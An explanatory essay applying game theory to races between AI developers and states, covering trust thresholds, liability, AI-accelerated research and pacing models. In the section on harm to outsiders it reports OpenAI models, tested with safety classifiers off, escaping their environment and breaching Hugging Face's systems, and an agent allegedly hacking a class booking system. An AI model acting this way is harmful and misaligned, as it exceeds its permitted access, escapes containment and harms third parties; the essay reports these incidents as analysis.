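A developer acts on what it believes the payoffs are. Suppose c is really 8 in the running example, but the developer thinks it is 12 because it underestimates how badly a rushed system would damage its business. It will refuse to cooperate at any level of trust, even though it should cooperate if p is above 0.75. Good evidence about the damage could change its mind without a fine or an agreement. Askell and colleagues say that when mistaken beliefs cause a collective action problem, correcting them can "solve" it.

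They list several beliefs that developers would do well to drop. One is that safety and security risks can be ignored, and another exaggerates how much developers' interests conflict. A third mistake is to focus on relative gains instead of absolute ones. A developer that cares only about its lead over an identical rival will value both mutual cooperation and mutual defection at zero. With c at 8 and b at −4, defecting alone puts it 12 points ahead, and cooperating alone puts it 12 points behind. It will therefore always defect, even though the same payoffs make a stag hunt in absolute terms.

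Beliefs about risk can determine whether there is a collective action problem to solve. In the race game that Fernández Domingos and Han ran, players shared an interest in safety only if the maximum risk of losing everything was above about 13%. A player who thought the risk was 10% would see no shared gain from safety, while one who thought it was 20% would see a dilemma. The players knew the risk, but AI developers have to estimate it and can disagree.

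*Against racing to AGI* applies this kind of argument to states. It begins with the payoffs that supporters of racing seem to assume: a = 3, b = 0, c = 4 and d = 2. It then lowers d to 1 to account for the added risks of a race, and c to 3 to account for its smaller rewards. Racing is then no longer better in every case, because a state whose rival cooperates gets 3 whether it races or cooperates.

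That is a smaller change than it may seem, because with these numbers the trust threshold is exactly 1. A state certain of its rival's restraint would be indifferent, and a state with any doubt should still race. The numbers are only meant to rank the outcomes, so the threshold shouldn't be taken literally. But the case against racing also has to rest on the paper's claim about p, that racing makes a state's rival more likely to race.

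*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race between states to build superintelligence is a stag hunt, because the dangers of war, loss of control and concentrated power are so great that each state would prefer restraint if it could count on the other. The main task would then be to build confidence, but the level required might be high. In one of the paper's examples, the United States thinks there is a 10% chance that it would lose control of a superintelligence it built. It also thinks there is a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States holds back, which it considers just as bad as losing control of its own. It therefore builds, and would hold back only if it were more than 90% sure that China would too.

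Accurate information can also make cooperation less likely. If a developer thinks c is 8 when it is actually 12, correcting the mistake gives it a reason to defect. Askell and colleagues expect that correcting the important errors will instead make cooperation more likely. This is plausible for developers that neglect safety risks, but it may not hold for every mistaken belief.

### Partial and accidental defection

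The condition still assumes, for simplicity, that a developer either cooperates or defects. In practice, a rival may not notice if a developer drops one test, or may not think it worth a response. Several small cuts could then add up to a large one without either developer clearly defecting.

Developers can also defect by accident, so a rival's good intentions are not enough to justify a high p. If a developer is 90% sure that its rival means to be careful, but sees a 20% chance that the rival will misjudge how much care its system needs, p is 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72. With a threshold of 0.75, the developer should defect even though it believes its rival means to be careful.

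### When more trust makes cooperation less attractive

In the game of Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other. Each wants the other to swerve, but a crash is the worst outcome for both. If swerving counts as cooperating, the best response to a driver who won't swerve is to cooperate. *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (2020) contrasts this with a prisoner's dilemma, where the best response to a defector is to defect. In the matrix, c is greater than a, as in a prisoner's dilemma, but b is greater than d.

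The starting example becomes a game of Chicken if d falls from 2 to −8, which could happen if two careless developers were likely to cause a disaster that hurt them both. A developer that thinks its rival is 50% likely to cooperate can expect 3 points from cooperating and 2 from defecting, so it should be careful. If it thinks its rival is 90% likely to cooperate, it can expect 8.6 points from cooperating and 10 from defecting, so it should cut corners. Cooperation is now rational only when p is below two thirds.

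Efforts to build trust could backfire in this situation, because a developer that expected its rival to be cautious would take more risks. Each would also have reason to seem reckless, in the hope that the other would back down. Askell and colleagues recognise this exception to their claim that trust promotes cooperation. The exception may matter for the most dangerous systems. *Against racing to AGI* raises the possibility that human extinction would be much worse for a state than domination by a rival. If a race made extinction likely enough, d would fall below b.

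It is often hard to tell which game people are in. In *GT-HARMBENCH*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.1 compare 1,612 catalogued AI risks with six standard games. It classed 604 as strategic and matched each of those to three games on average, partly because the researchers had told it to include every game that plausibly fitted. Cobben and colleagues associate races to build more capable systems with the prisoner's dilemma, brinkmanship with Chicken, and the adoption of safe practices with the stag hunt. The same two developers could be in all three games at once, so news that a rival is being careful might encourage one of them to adopt a shared testing standard and also to take more risks with its next model.

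## How general-purpose systems change the payoffs

Higher stakes don't by themselves make cooperation harder. In the version of the running example where a = 10, b = −4, c = 8 and d = 2, a developer should cooperate if it is more than 75% sure its rival will. If a new system can serve ten markets instead of one, and all four payoffs grow tenfold, cooperating with a careful rival gains the developer 20 points instead of 2, and being careful when its rival isn't loses it 60 points instead of 6. The trust threshold is 60/(20 + 60), which is still 0.75.

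The same thing happens with any positive multiplier k, because k cancels:

p* = k(d − b) / (k(a − c) + k(d − b)) = (d − b) / ((a − c) + (d − b))

Two developers who both cut corners now forgo 80 points each instead of 8, but they need no more trust than before to avoid that loss. Generality makes cooperation harder only if it changes the payoffs unevenly, for instance by raising the reward for cutting corners more than the reward for being careful together. In 2019, when general-purpose systems were mostly a prospect, Askell and colleagues gave several reasons to expect such uneven changes, and there is now some evidence to compare with those reasons.

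### A lead in many markets

A company with the best general-purpose model can win customers in law, software and customer service at once, while a company with the best fraud detector wins only customers who want to detect fraud. Askell and colleagues note that a large first mover can also spread its past research spending over more applications.

The threshold changes only if the lead itself becomes more valuable. More markets alone aren't enough, since two careful developers would share those too. A lead could become more valuable if winning customers now helps a company build the best system later. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, describes a "flywheel" in which revenue pays for computing power. He calculates that the revenue of the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate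 of 8-fold in 2026. If the flywheel works, a developer that gains customers by skipping tests can also afford a bigger next model. That raises c and lowers b for the careful rival that lost those customers.

Todd's figures for individual companies fit this story less well. OpenAI started with the larger share, but its revenue has been growing three- to fourfold a year while Anthropic's has been growing about tenfold, so OpenAI's lead evidently did not keep Anthropic from gaining on it.

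Goldstein and Salib (2026), a philosopher and a law professor, give reasons why a leading AI developer might not keep its lead. They write that training the best model in the world is enormously expensive, but training one just as good six months later is cheap. Their example is DeepSeek's v3, which followed OpenAI's GPT-4o. They also argue that advances in reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results, have made data from users less important, so a company with more customers doesn't automatically end up with a better model.

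If a lead lasts only six months, coming first is worth less than in the pessimistic models. But a developer that spends three extra months on testing would give up half of that lead, so developers may still be tempted to hurry even when the prize is modest.

At the other extreme, Askell and colleagues consider a system that leaps years ahead of all others. They imagine a company today with tools for attacking and defending computers that are more than a decade ahead of the rest. The company could use them to undermine competitors or seize resources, so its gains would hardly depend on whether customers liked the product. This could happen without a single jump in progress, because a small lead can grow into a very large one if progress is continuous but fast enough.

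### Tests that can't cover every use

Because a general-purpose system has so many uses, testing it carefully takes more work than testing a narrow one. In the example with a threshold of 0.75, if this extra work lowers both a and b by one point, the threshold rises to 0.875. If it lowers them by two points, the threshold rises to 1, and no realistic amount of trust is enough.

The extra testing may also show less than it used to. According to Benzinga (2026), Anthropic warned in its August 2026 risk report that its most concrete capability tests, which measured AI's ability to do AI research, had begun to "saturate", meaning they no longer registered improvements. Anthropic lowered its confidence in its conclusions as a result.

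Staff surveys are weak evidence about automated research. In May, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the claims about automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, and METR objected to the survey's sample size, coarse questions and framing. METR's earlier research had found that people answer such surveys inaccurately.

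Weak tests raise costs and also reduce trust. A rival can't learn much about whether Anthropic is being careful from a test that every new model passes. Weak tests also reduce the benefit of being careful. If testing catches only half of the dangerous failures it once caught, skipping it adds only half as much risk as before.

### Harm to people outside the market

Narrow products can harm bystanders too. Askell and colleagues mention a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagens with a possible brake fault, which endangered pedestrians as well as drivers. But a car can only hit people near it, while a general-purpose system that can use the internet might harm anyone whose computer is online.

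In July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, found an intruder in its systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an attack run entirely by an autonomous AI agent, which took many thousands of actions over a weekend. The agent accessed some internal datasets and several credentials, but the company found no tampering with the public models it hosts. Five days after the disclosure, OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

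OpenAI had been testing the models. In Mondaq's *When AI Becomes the Hacker*, lawyers write that the company chose to turn off its safety classifiers, which screen for harmful activity, and ran models with hacking abilities in an environment that failed to contain them. Hugging Face's chief executive said he strongly believed there was "no malicious intent", but Hugging Face still had to rebuild machines, replace credentials and hire outside investigators. The lawyers quote the economist Alex Tabarrok, who calls the costs that a lab's test imposes on third parties "a classic externality".

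The harm was small compared with the disasters that worry AI researchers. OpenAI later disclosed breaches of several other public services. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, describes the reported loss of data as fairly benign, because the data were answers to a hacking benchmark. He also relays a Reuters report that OpenAI took nearly a week to realise it was responsible for the Hugging Face breach, and until then it could not take that harm into account in its decisions.

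OpenAI may yet bear some of the cost. More than a dozen state attorneys general have asked it to preserve documents about the incident, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026). Axios also describes a more ordinary case, in which an Australian asked his AI agent to get him into a full fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and bumped someone else from the class. The customer got what he wanted, so the developer had no market incentive to prevent it.

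The Hugging Face breach also showed how precautions can lose a developer business. When Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, the providers' safeguards blocked them because they couldn't distinguish people investigating an attack from people carrying one out. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that they could run on their own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in-house. Hugging Face says this is not an argument against safeguards. Still, the careful providers lost this work to a model without the same restrictions, which is what a low b means. Generality makes such losses more likely, since the skills that make a model useful to a defender also make it useful to an attacker.

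### Losses that no company could pay

A company that is liable for harm can pay only as much as it has. Askell and colleagues expect this limit to matter more as systems become more general, because people will rely on them in more places where failure is disastrous. Their examples are systems that control national power grids or nuclear weapons, or that someone could use to undermine those grids or weapons. An insurer might not be able to cover such losses either. Some victims might not be born yet, so they could neither sue the company nor stop buying from it.

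Even when a company could afford to compensate victims, the victims would still have to win in court. The legal scholar Ryan Calo told Axios that if American courts see AI as socially useful, they are unlikely to hold its makers strictly liable, which would mean making them pay even if they had not been careless. Victims would then have to prove that a company was negligent in how it tested, released, monitored or safeguarded its system, which is difficult while there is no agreement on what counts as reasonable care.

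In theory, a negligence rule works like the fine in the earlier example, because only careless developers pay. Calo thinks it can push companies toward better testing, as it has in computer security. Anat Lior, another law professor, points out that courts don't always need to understand how a system works. If a self-driving car runs a red light, a court can infer fault from that alone.

Ramakrishnan would extend this kind of reasoning to foundation models, the large models that other companies build products on. If a model did something closely resembling a serious human wrong, or clearly failed to perform as safely as people could legitimately expect, the victim could take the case to a jury without further evidence of carelessness. Porcaro goes further and calls advanced AI "ultrahazardous", a label American courts have used for activities such as blasting, for which they impose strict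 liability.

Under any of these rules, a developer may share responsibility with the companies that host and adapt its model and the user who gives the model a task. Axios notes that open models make responsibility even harder to assign. The threat of a lawsuit lowers a developer's c and d less if it expects to pay only part of the damages.

### Rules written for one kind of harm

Governments mostly regulate products by their intended use. A drug regulator, for instance, approves a medicine for particular illnesses. A general-purpose system may give medical advice in one conversation and write banking software in the next, and no single sector's regulator is responsible for both.

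Existing rules on AI are similarly scattered. According to Axios, the main AI-specific federal law in the United States as of August 2026 was the Take It Down Act, which bans publishing intimate images of people without their consent and requires platforms to remove reported ones within 48 hours. The European Union could fine companies for failing to disclose some uses of AI or to label some of its output, but its more consequential rules for high-risk systems were still to come. American patients were suing health insurers under existing law, alleging that AI systems had wrongly denied them care. Each measure addresses a real problem, but none sets a minimum standard for a model in all its uses.

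Gaps like these weaken penalties. In the original example, with c at 12, a fine of 4 points for carelessness lowered the threshold to 0.5. Suppose regulators can impose that fine only in sectors that account for half of a developer's business, so the expected fine is 2 points. Then c is 10, d is 0, and the threshold is 1.

But partial coverage could do more than this suggests. If a developer sells the same model to hospitals and advertisers, and hospitals insist on a higher safety standard, making one model that meets the standard may be cheaper than maintaining two. The advertisers would then get a safer model as well, but only if the safety work improves the model itself. A filter that the developer adds only for hospitals would not protect other customers.

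### Systems that speed up AI research

A general-purpose system that writes code and runs experiments can help build its own successor, which a narrow system such as a fraud detector can't do. This may be the most important way in which generality changes the race.

AI developers already use their models heavily to write code. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude now writes more than 80% of its merged code* reports that a typical Anthropic engineer was adding eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021 to 2025. But Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures quantity and not quality.

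To better measure how fast Anthropic was improving its models, METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks between August and October 2026, interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that the pace was probably about twice that of March 2024 to October 2025, but they were very uncertain and would not have been surprised by a multiple near 1.3 or 3.

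The public part of their case relies on an index that combines scores on many benchmarks. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

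Outsiders would have had trouble seeing the change from released products alone. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI building better AI), Mowshowitz (2026) argues that the public models fit a single jump followed by progress at the old rate, but the unreleased models don't fit that pattern.

#### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

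METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR's researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. The researchers thought other factors had probably contributed in late 2025.

A change in the type of model may also explain the speed-up. *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, by the research group Epoch AI, found faster progress on three of four measures and linked it to reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. Those models improved two to three times as fast as others. But Anthropic was already selling reasoning models well before October 2025, so the switch to them can't easily explain a further speed-up after that date.

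Readers can't check the 80% figure, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic says it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a small collective action problem, because everyone would benefit from knowing how fast AI is improving itself, but a company that publishes the evidence may help its rivals catch up.

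If the estimate is right, AI must be speeding up individual researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Progress comes partly from more computing power and partly from better methods. Suppose each used to contribute half. If total progress doubles while growth in computing power stays the same, methods have to improve three times as fast. If methods used to contribute two thirds, they have to improve two and a half times as fast.

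Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If experiments and labor matter about equally, as Cotra assumes, tripling the output of new methods with the same computing power requires nine times as much labor. Allowing for some uncertainty, she puts the range at four to nine times. Good ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which raises her rough estimate to ten times. Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about twelve times. Cotra's estimate depends on a very simple model, and she says the true figure could be substantially higher or lower.

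#### What faster research does to the race

A three-month delay for safety testing used to set a developer back three months of progress. At double speed, it sets the developer back six months at the old rate, and METR's range of 1.3 to 3 implies a loss of roughly four to nine months. That lowers b and raises c. A developer that gets ahead by cutting corners can also use its better model to help build the next one. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic has said that one company stopping would change who leads without achieving anything wider. This belief is convenient for a leading company, but it is also what one would expect if b is very low.

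It is less clear that leaders will pull away from their rivals. If all developers get the same help from AI, a company that is three months behind stays three months behind, though each of those months matters more. METR studied only one company, so its assessment doesn't settle this.

Safety work could speed up too. If AI cut a three-month test to six weeks while capabilities advanced twice as fast, a developer that paused for the test would forgo as much progress as before. Chan and Huamani report Amodei's fear that AI's self-improvement could instead "outrun our ability to understand and control these systems". METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant and fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training a model. It also found no bottleneck, such as a shortage of data or computing power, holding Anthropic back.

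### When more danger makes cooperation easier

So far, generality has mostly made cooperation harder. It can also make cooperation easier, because a developer has more reason to be careful if a disaster would hurt the developer itself.

Return to the original payoffs, a = 10, b = −4, c = 12 and d = 2, with which defection always pays. Suppose that a disaster would cost each developer L points. Its probability is 1% if both cooperate, 3% if one defects and 5% if both defect. The payoffs become:

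- a = 10 − 0.01L
- b = −4 − 0.03L
- c = 12 − 0.03L
- d = 2 − 0.05L

| L | a | b | c | d | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | −4 | 12 | 2 | Defection always pays |
| 100 | 9 | −7 | 9 | −3 | Defection just stops paying against a cooperator |
| 200 | 8 | −10 | 6 | −8 | Trust threshold of 0.5 |
| 400 | 6 | −16 | 0 | −18 | Cooperation always pays |

A developer that becomes careful lowers the chance of disaster by two percentage points, whatever its rival does. This is worth 0.02L to the developer, where L is its loss from a disaster. When L exceeds 300, that benefit outweighs even the 6 payoff points that a careful developer loses to a careless rival.

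The result depends on how the risks combine. Suppose one careless developer is as dangerous as two, so that the probability of disaster is 1% if both are careful and 5% otherwise. Being careful then does nothing to protect a developer from a careless rival, so each should be careful only if it thinks the other is likely enough to be careful too. The threshold for that probability is 0.5 at L = 200 and 0.3 at L = 400, but it never reaches zero, so some trust is always necessary. If the probability of disaster instead rises from 1% to 5% only when both are careless, the developers are in a game of Chicken at L = 200, and each should be careful only if it thinks the other is *less* than 50% likely to be.

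The loss needed to deter defection also depends on a developer's beliefs. If a developer thinks its care lowers the chance of disaster by only 0.2 percentage points, L must be ten times as large, at 1,000, before defecting against a cooperator stops being advantageous.

#### A wider lead

Suppose that generality makes a lead more valuable as well as making a disaster worse. Before subtracting disaster losses, c rises from 12 to 24 and b falls from −4 to −16. At L = 200, the payoffs are a = 8, b = −22, c = 18 and d = −8. A developer gains 10 points by defecting against a cooperator and 14 by defecting against a defector, so defecting is again the better choice whatever the other developer does.

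With the original probabilities, the loss L must be at least 50 times the advantage of defecting against a cooperator to cancel that advantage. A loss of 100 was enough when the advantage was 2 points, but the wider lead raises the advantage to 14 points and the required loss to 700. Greater danger therefore discourages defection only if the loss grows faster than the value of a lead. If both grow tenfold along with everything else, the required ratio is still 50.

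#### A limit on what a company can lose

With the narrower lead, suppose that a company is worth only 50 points and so can lose no more than that. However large the disaster, the company acts as if L were 50. Its payoffs are a = 9.5, b = −5.5, c = 10.5 and d = −0.5, so it does better by defecting whatever its rival does. If the disaster would do 10,000 points of harm to the public, a company that defects against a careful rival gains one point and adds 200 points of expected harm for everyone else.

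This limit applies only to financial losses, and the people who run companies can lose more than money. Askell and colleagues observe that a disaster affecting much of the population is not entirely an externality if it also harms the company or its customers, although the company may still give it too little weight. An executive who expects an AI disaster to kill people everywhere has a personal reason to be careful that bankruptcy law can't remove.

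The limit also rises as companies become more valuable. A company worth 150 points, facing a disaster at least that large, should cooperate if it is more than 75% sure its rival will cooperate. In early November 2026, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public in what Chan and Huamani said could be the largest such offering ever, so it has a great deal to lose. But investors pay that much partly because they expect the company to stay near the front, so falling behind would also cost it more.

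## When rivals hold back over time without being forced

A company that rushes out one AI model will compete with the same rivals over the next, and they can respond by rushing too. If the company cares enough about those later rounds, it may stay careful even though cutting corners would benefit it in any single round.

With the starting payoffs, a = 10, b = −4, c = 12 and d = 2, a developer always scores higher by defecting if the two meet only once. Suppose instead that they meet repeatedly and both follow a grim trigger strategy, cooperating until someone defects and then defecting forever. The discount factor, δ, is the value today of a point earned one round later. It is below 1 if a developer is impatient or doubts that there will be another round.

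- Cooperating in every round is worth a + δa + δ²a + …, which equals a/(1 − δ).
- Defecting brings c now and d in every later round, which is worth c + δd/(1 − δ).

Cooperating is at least as good when

δ ≥ (c − a) / (c − d)

With the starting payoffs, δ must be at least 2/10, or 0.2, so a developer should cooperate if it values the next round at least a fifth as much as this one. If a lead is worth much more, so that c is 40, the minimum rises to 30/38, or about 0.79.

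The threat is credible, because a developer whose rival has started to defect does best to defect as well. Dasdan, who applies this arrangement to AI governance, notes that punishments harsher than a return to mutual defection might sustain cooperation where the grim trigger can't. But the developers may not settle on cooperation, because it is also a Nash equilibrium for both to defect in every round, each expecting the other to do the same.

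Doubt that the race will continue matters as much as impatience. Suppose a developer discounts next year's profits by only 5% but thinks there is a 30% chance that the race will be over by then. Its discount factor is 0.95 × 0.7, or about 0.67. That is more than enough to sustain restraint when c is 12, but too low when c is 40.

Detection also takes time. If a defection stays hidden for one extra round, the defector collects c twice before the punishment starts. The condition then applies to δ² instead of δ, so the minimum discount factor rises to the square root of its earlier value.

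| | Rival responds after one round | After two rounds | After four rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| c = 12 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| c = 40 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.94 |

*Test-then-Punish* (2026) studies players who judge one another from statistical evidence and finds the same pattern. If a deviation can go undetected for τ rounds, the condition involves δ to the power τ. Such players also run a small risk of punishing someone who did nothing wrong. Under a grim trigger, one false alarm ends cooperation for good, so a 5% chance of a false alarm in each round would end it after 20 rounds on average.

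### When a lead ends the game

The grim trigger deters a developer only if its rivals can still respond. Suppose a defector gains a lead nobody can ever challenge, and so collects c in every later round. Since c is greater than a, a developer should defect no matter how patient it is.

If a defection has only a probability q of being decisive in this way, the condition becomes

δ ≥ (c − a) / ((1 − q)(c − d))

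When c is 12, restraint requires a discount factor of at least 0.4 if q is 50%, and it becomes impossible once q exceeds 80%. Raising c to 40 lowers that threshold to 21%. A large prize and a decisive lead are therefore much more dangerous together than either is alone.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, studies a pause between two countries in which nobody can punish a secret advance after it succeeds. Deterrence therefore depends entirely on the chance that the rival notices while it can still restart its own program. If that chance is x, defecting is worth xd + (1 − x)c, so for the pause to hold, x must be at least (c − a)/(c − d). This is the same fraction as before, but it is now a probability of detection. The minimum is 20% with c at 12, 79% with c at 40, and 32% with Gan's own payoffs.

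Countries also have less time to notice a rival's secret restart the longer a pause lasts. In Gan's example, computing power doubles every six months whether or not anyone is using it to advance AI. If a country that is six months behind secretly restarts at the beginning of the pause, it needs 12 months to catch the paused leader. If it restarts after a year, it needs 8.6 months, and after two years, 5.7. The countries therefore have to watch each other more and more closely, and after 18.9 months the monitoring costs more than the pause is worth to them. If both also commit to the same safety research, the pause can last 25.5 months.

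Those dates depend on payoffs and costs that Gan chose for illustration, and on treating any overtaking as decisive. In the same example, a follower that breaks out at the start of a 36-month pause overtakes the paused leader, but the leader then restarts and still reaches the final milestone first.

### Pacing and racing

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh model two firms that choose their speed continuously rather than in rounds, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and society's preparations, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Once that firm is above it, a disaster could happen at any time, and the risk stays the same or rises as the firm moves further above the threshold. A disaster permanently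 ends both firms' profits.

A firm's profits grow at rate α when its own capability advances at full speed, and shrink at rate β when its rival's does. Since α is greater than β, both firms gain if they advance together. Both firms discount future profits at rate r.

Suppose both firms start at the threshold. If they pace, they advance at speed g, so their profits grow at rate g(α − β) without any risk. If they race, their profits grow at rate α − β until disaster strikes. For each unit of current profit, a firm can expect:

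- 1/(r − g(α − β)) if both pace
- 1/(r − (α − β) + λ) if both race

Here λ is the "effective hazard", the constant rate of disaster that would make racing worth as much as it is under the true, changing risk. Comparing the two expressions shows that joint pacing is at least as good as joint racing when

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

The right-hand side is the profit growth the firms give up by slowing down together. Pacing is worthwhile if the risk of disaster is at least that large.

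In the paper's example, α = 2, β = 1, r = 3, g = 0.5 and λ = 0.9. Joint pacing is worth 1/2.5, or 0.4, and joint racing 1/2.9, or about 0.34. The firms prefer joint pacing as long as λ is at least 0.5.

### Three regions

This comparison doesn't settle what self-interested firms will do, just as knowing that a is greater than d doesn't settle what happens in a prisoner's dilemma. Fudenberg and Koh therefore work out when each course is an equilibrium. Assuming that each firm's speed depends only on where the firms and the threshold currently stand, they find two cutoffs.

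| Effective hazard | In the example | Which strategies are equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Only racing |
| From (1 − g)(α − β) to (1 − g)α | 0.5 to 1 | Both racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 1 | Only pacing |

The lower cutoff is the same as the condition for preferring joint pacing. A firm that races forever from the threshold gets at least the joint racing payoff, whatever its rival does, so it won't keep pacing if pacing offers less. If pacing offers more, it can last, because each firm sees at once when the other speeds up and can respond before the defector gets a head start. This is like a repeated game with very short rounds and a discount factor close to 1.

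The upper cutoff comes from a leader's choice when its rival always races. If the leader slows to speed g for a while, it gives up profit growth of (1 − g)α and avoids the risk. Its rival's progress hurts it either way, so β doesn't affect the choice. The leader will slow down on its own only if λ is above (1 − g)α.

Between the cutoffs, the firms are in something like a stag hunt. In the paper's example, a firm with a small lead stands exactly at the threshold. If it slows down and its rival later paces with it, both end up permanently safe. If the rival races throughout, slowing down until the rival catches up is worth 0.3396 to the leader, compared with 0.3448 for racing at once. That small loss is enough to keep a profit-maximising firm racing. In January 2026, interviewers at the World Economic Forum asked Demis Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too,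 and he answered "I think so". We would expect that answer from a firm in the middle region, though a firm in the top region could give it too.

Pacing can also fail because the firms start too late. Tied firms slightly above the threshold pause until safety catches up, but if they are far above it, they would lose too much by waiting, so they race. With a constant hazard of 0.9, the formulas imply that they would wait at most 0.12 units of time.

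### How much danger it takes

The model's unit of time is arbitrary, but setting it to a year shows how demanding the conditions are. Racing then multiplies each firm's profits by about 2.7 annually, and frontier companies' revenue has recently grown even faster than that. But a hazard of 0.9 means a 59% chance of disaster within a year, and the lower cutoff of 0.5 means a 39% chance. The firms are also so impatient that they value a dollar next year at five cents today.

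If one unit of time is 30 years, the example has a discount rate of 10% a year and a hazard of 3% a year, which sound more reasonable. But racing then raises profits by only about 3% a year, far less than in the AI industry. When profits are growing quickly, a firm that cares only about profit won't slow down unless it sees an enormous risk.

Fudenberg and Koh assume that a firm loses only profits in a disaster. They point out that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also counted some of the harm to society. They also assume that both firms know where the safety threshold is, and that it rises without any effort from the firms. Real developers have to do much of the safety research themselves and can disagree about how far it has progressed.

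Faster safety progress makes pacing easier, mainly because firms that keep to the threshold give up less growth. With a constant hazard of 0.9 and the other numbers unchanged, racing is the only equilibrium if g is below 0.1, both racing and pacing are equilibria if g is between 0.1 and 0.55, and pacing is the only equilibrium if g is higher. However, if risk rises gradually from zero as firms pass the threshold, racing can be an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as capabilities.

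Greater patience helps when the risk grows with distance from the threshold, because patient firms give more weight to the dangerous later stages of a race. If the risk is constant, patience does not affect the cutoffs.

### Hidden capabilities

A developer may have much stronger models than it has released. Fudenberg and Koh model this by assuming that a new capability becomes visible, and starts to affect profits and risk, only after a delay of L. A firm that races while its rival paces can therefore build a lead of L(1 − g) before the rival finds out. The rival can then race too, but it can't undo the lead.

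Below the lower cutoff, pacing always fails, and above the upper one, it can survive any delay. Between them, pacing is an equilibrium only if the delay L is short enough. Under the formulas, the longest tolerable delay is about 0.61 units of time at a constant hazard of 0.9, but only 0.09 at 0.6. If a unit is a year, those delays are about seven months and one month. Firms that are only just willing to pace therefore need to see each other's progress almost immediately.

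In an earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) find that faster news can also make restraint harder. They model two firms that can stop but never restart. Only advancing the frontier is dangerous, so the risk disappears once both have stopped. Each firm thinks its rival might be one that never stops.

If trust is low enough, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At intermediate levels of trust, stopping immediately and racing forever are both equilibria. When trust is high, two firms that are willing to stop will very rarely race forever.

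In one example, each firm thinks there is about an 8% chance that its rival is willing to stop. If news of a stop takes three units of time to arrive on average, the firms can stop together on an agreed date. If it takes one unit, they can't, because each would rather keep going until it has confirmed that the other has stopped. If it takes half a unit, stopping first becomes worthwhile, because a willing rival will soon follow.

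This reversal depends on stops being permanent, so a developer that stops and then discovers that its rival hasn't is left at a disadvantage. A real developer could restart after pausing, as in the later model, where a shorter delay never makes pacing harder to sustain.

### Short races and long ones

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, reach a related conclusion without assuming that developers calculate so carefully. They simulate a population of developers who tend to copy whichever strategy is earning more. Pairs of developers run a race with a fixed number of steps, much like the one that Fernández Domingos and Han later tested on people. Unsafe developers move s times as fast as safe ones, but they risk a setback that wipes out their earnings, and they lose that round's income if they are found out.

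Each developer can follow one of three strategies: always safe, always unsafe, or "conditionally safe", which begins safely and then copies the other developer's last move. The conditionally safe strategy is a more forgiving version of the grim trigger, because a developer using it returns to safety after its rival does.

In a short race, the final prize outweighs everything else. Two developers share it whether both are safe or both are unsafe. If both are unsafe, they get it s times as fast, but each keeps its earnings only if it avoids a setback. Both are therefore better off if both are safe when the probability of a setback is above 1 − 1/s.

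Safety spreads through the population only when that probability is above 1 − 1/(3s). The 3 appears because, when a developer is equally likely to meet a safe or an unsafe rival, its expected share of the prize is three times as large if it is unsafe. An unsafe developer wins the whole prize against a safe rival and half against an unsafe one, while a safe developer wins half against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one.

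With s = 1.5, the thresholds are 33% and 78%. Between those thresholds, developers would all do better if they were all safe, but unsafe development takes over. Conditional safety doesn't help, because a single safe round against an unsafe rival is enough to lose the race.

In a long race, income from products matters more than the prize. In the paper's main example, the prize is worth 10,000 and the market is worth 4 per round. The prize therefore averages 100 per round in a race of 100 rounds, but only 0.01 in a race of a million. In the longer race, a conditionally safe developer loses little in its first round with an unsafe rival and is not exploited after that. Safe and conditionally safe developers come to dominate, and unsafe development survives mainly where both setbacks and detection are unlikely. In an earlier version of the paper, *Modelling the Safety and Surveillance of the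 AI Race*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) conclude that reciprocity can be enough in a long race even when monitoring is weak.

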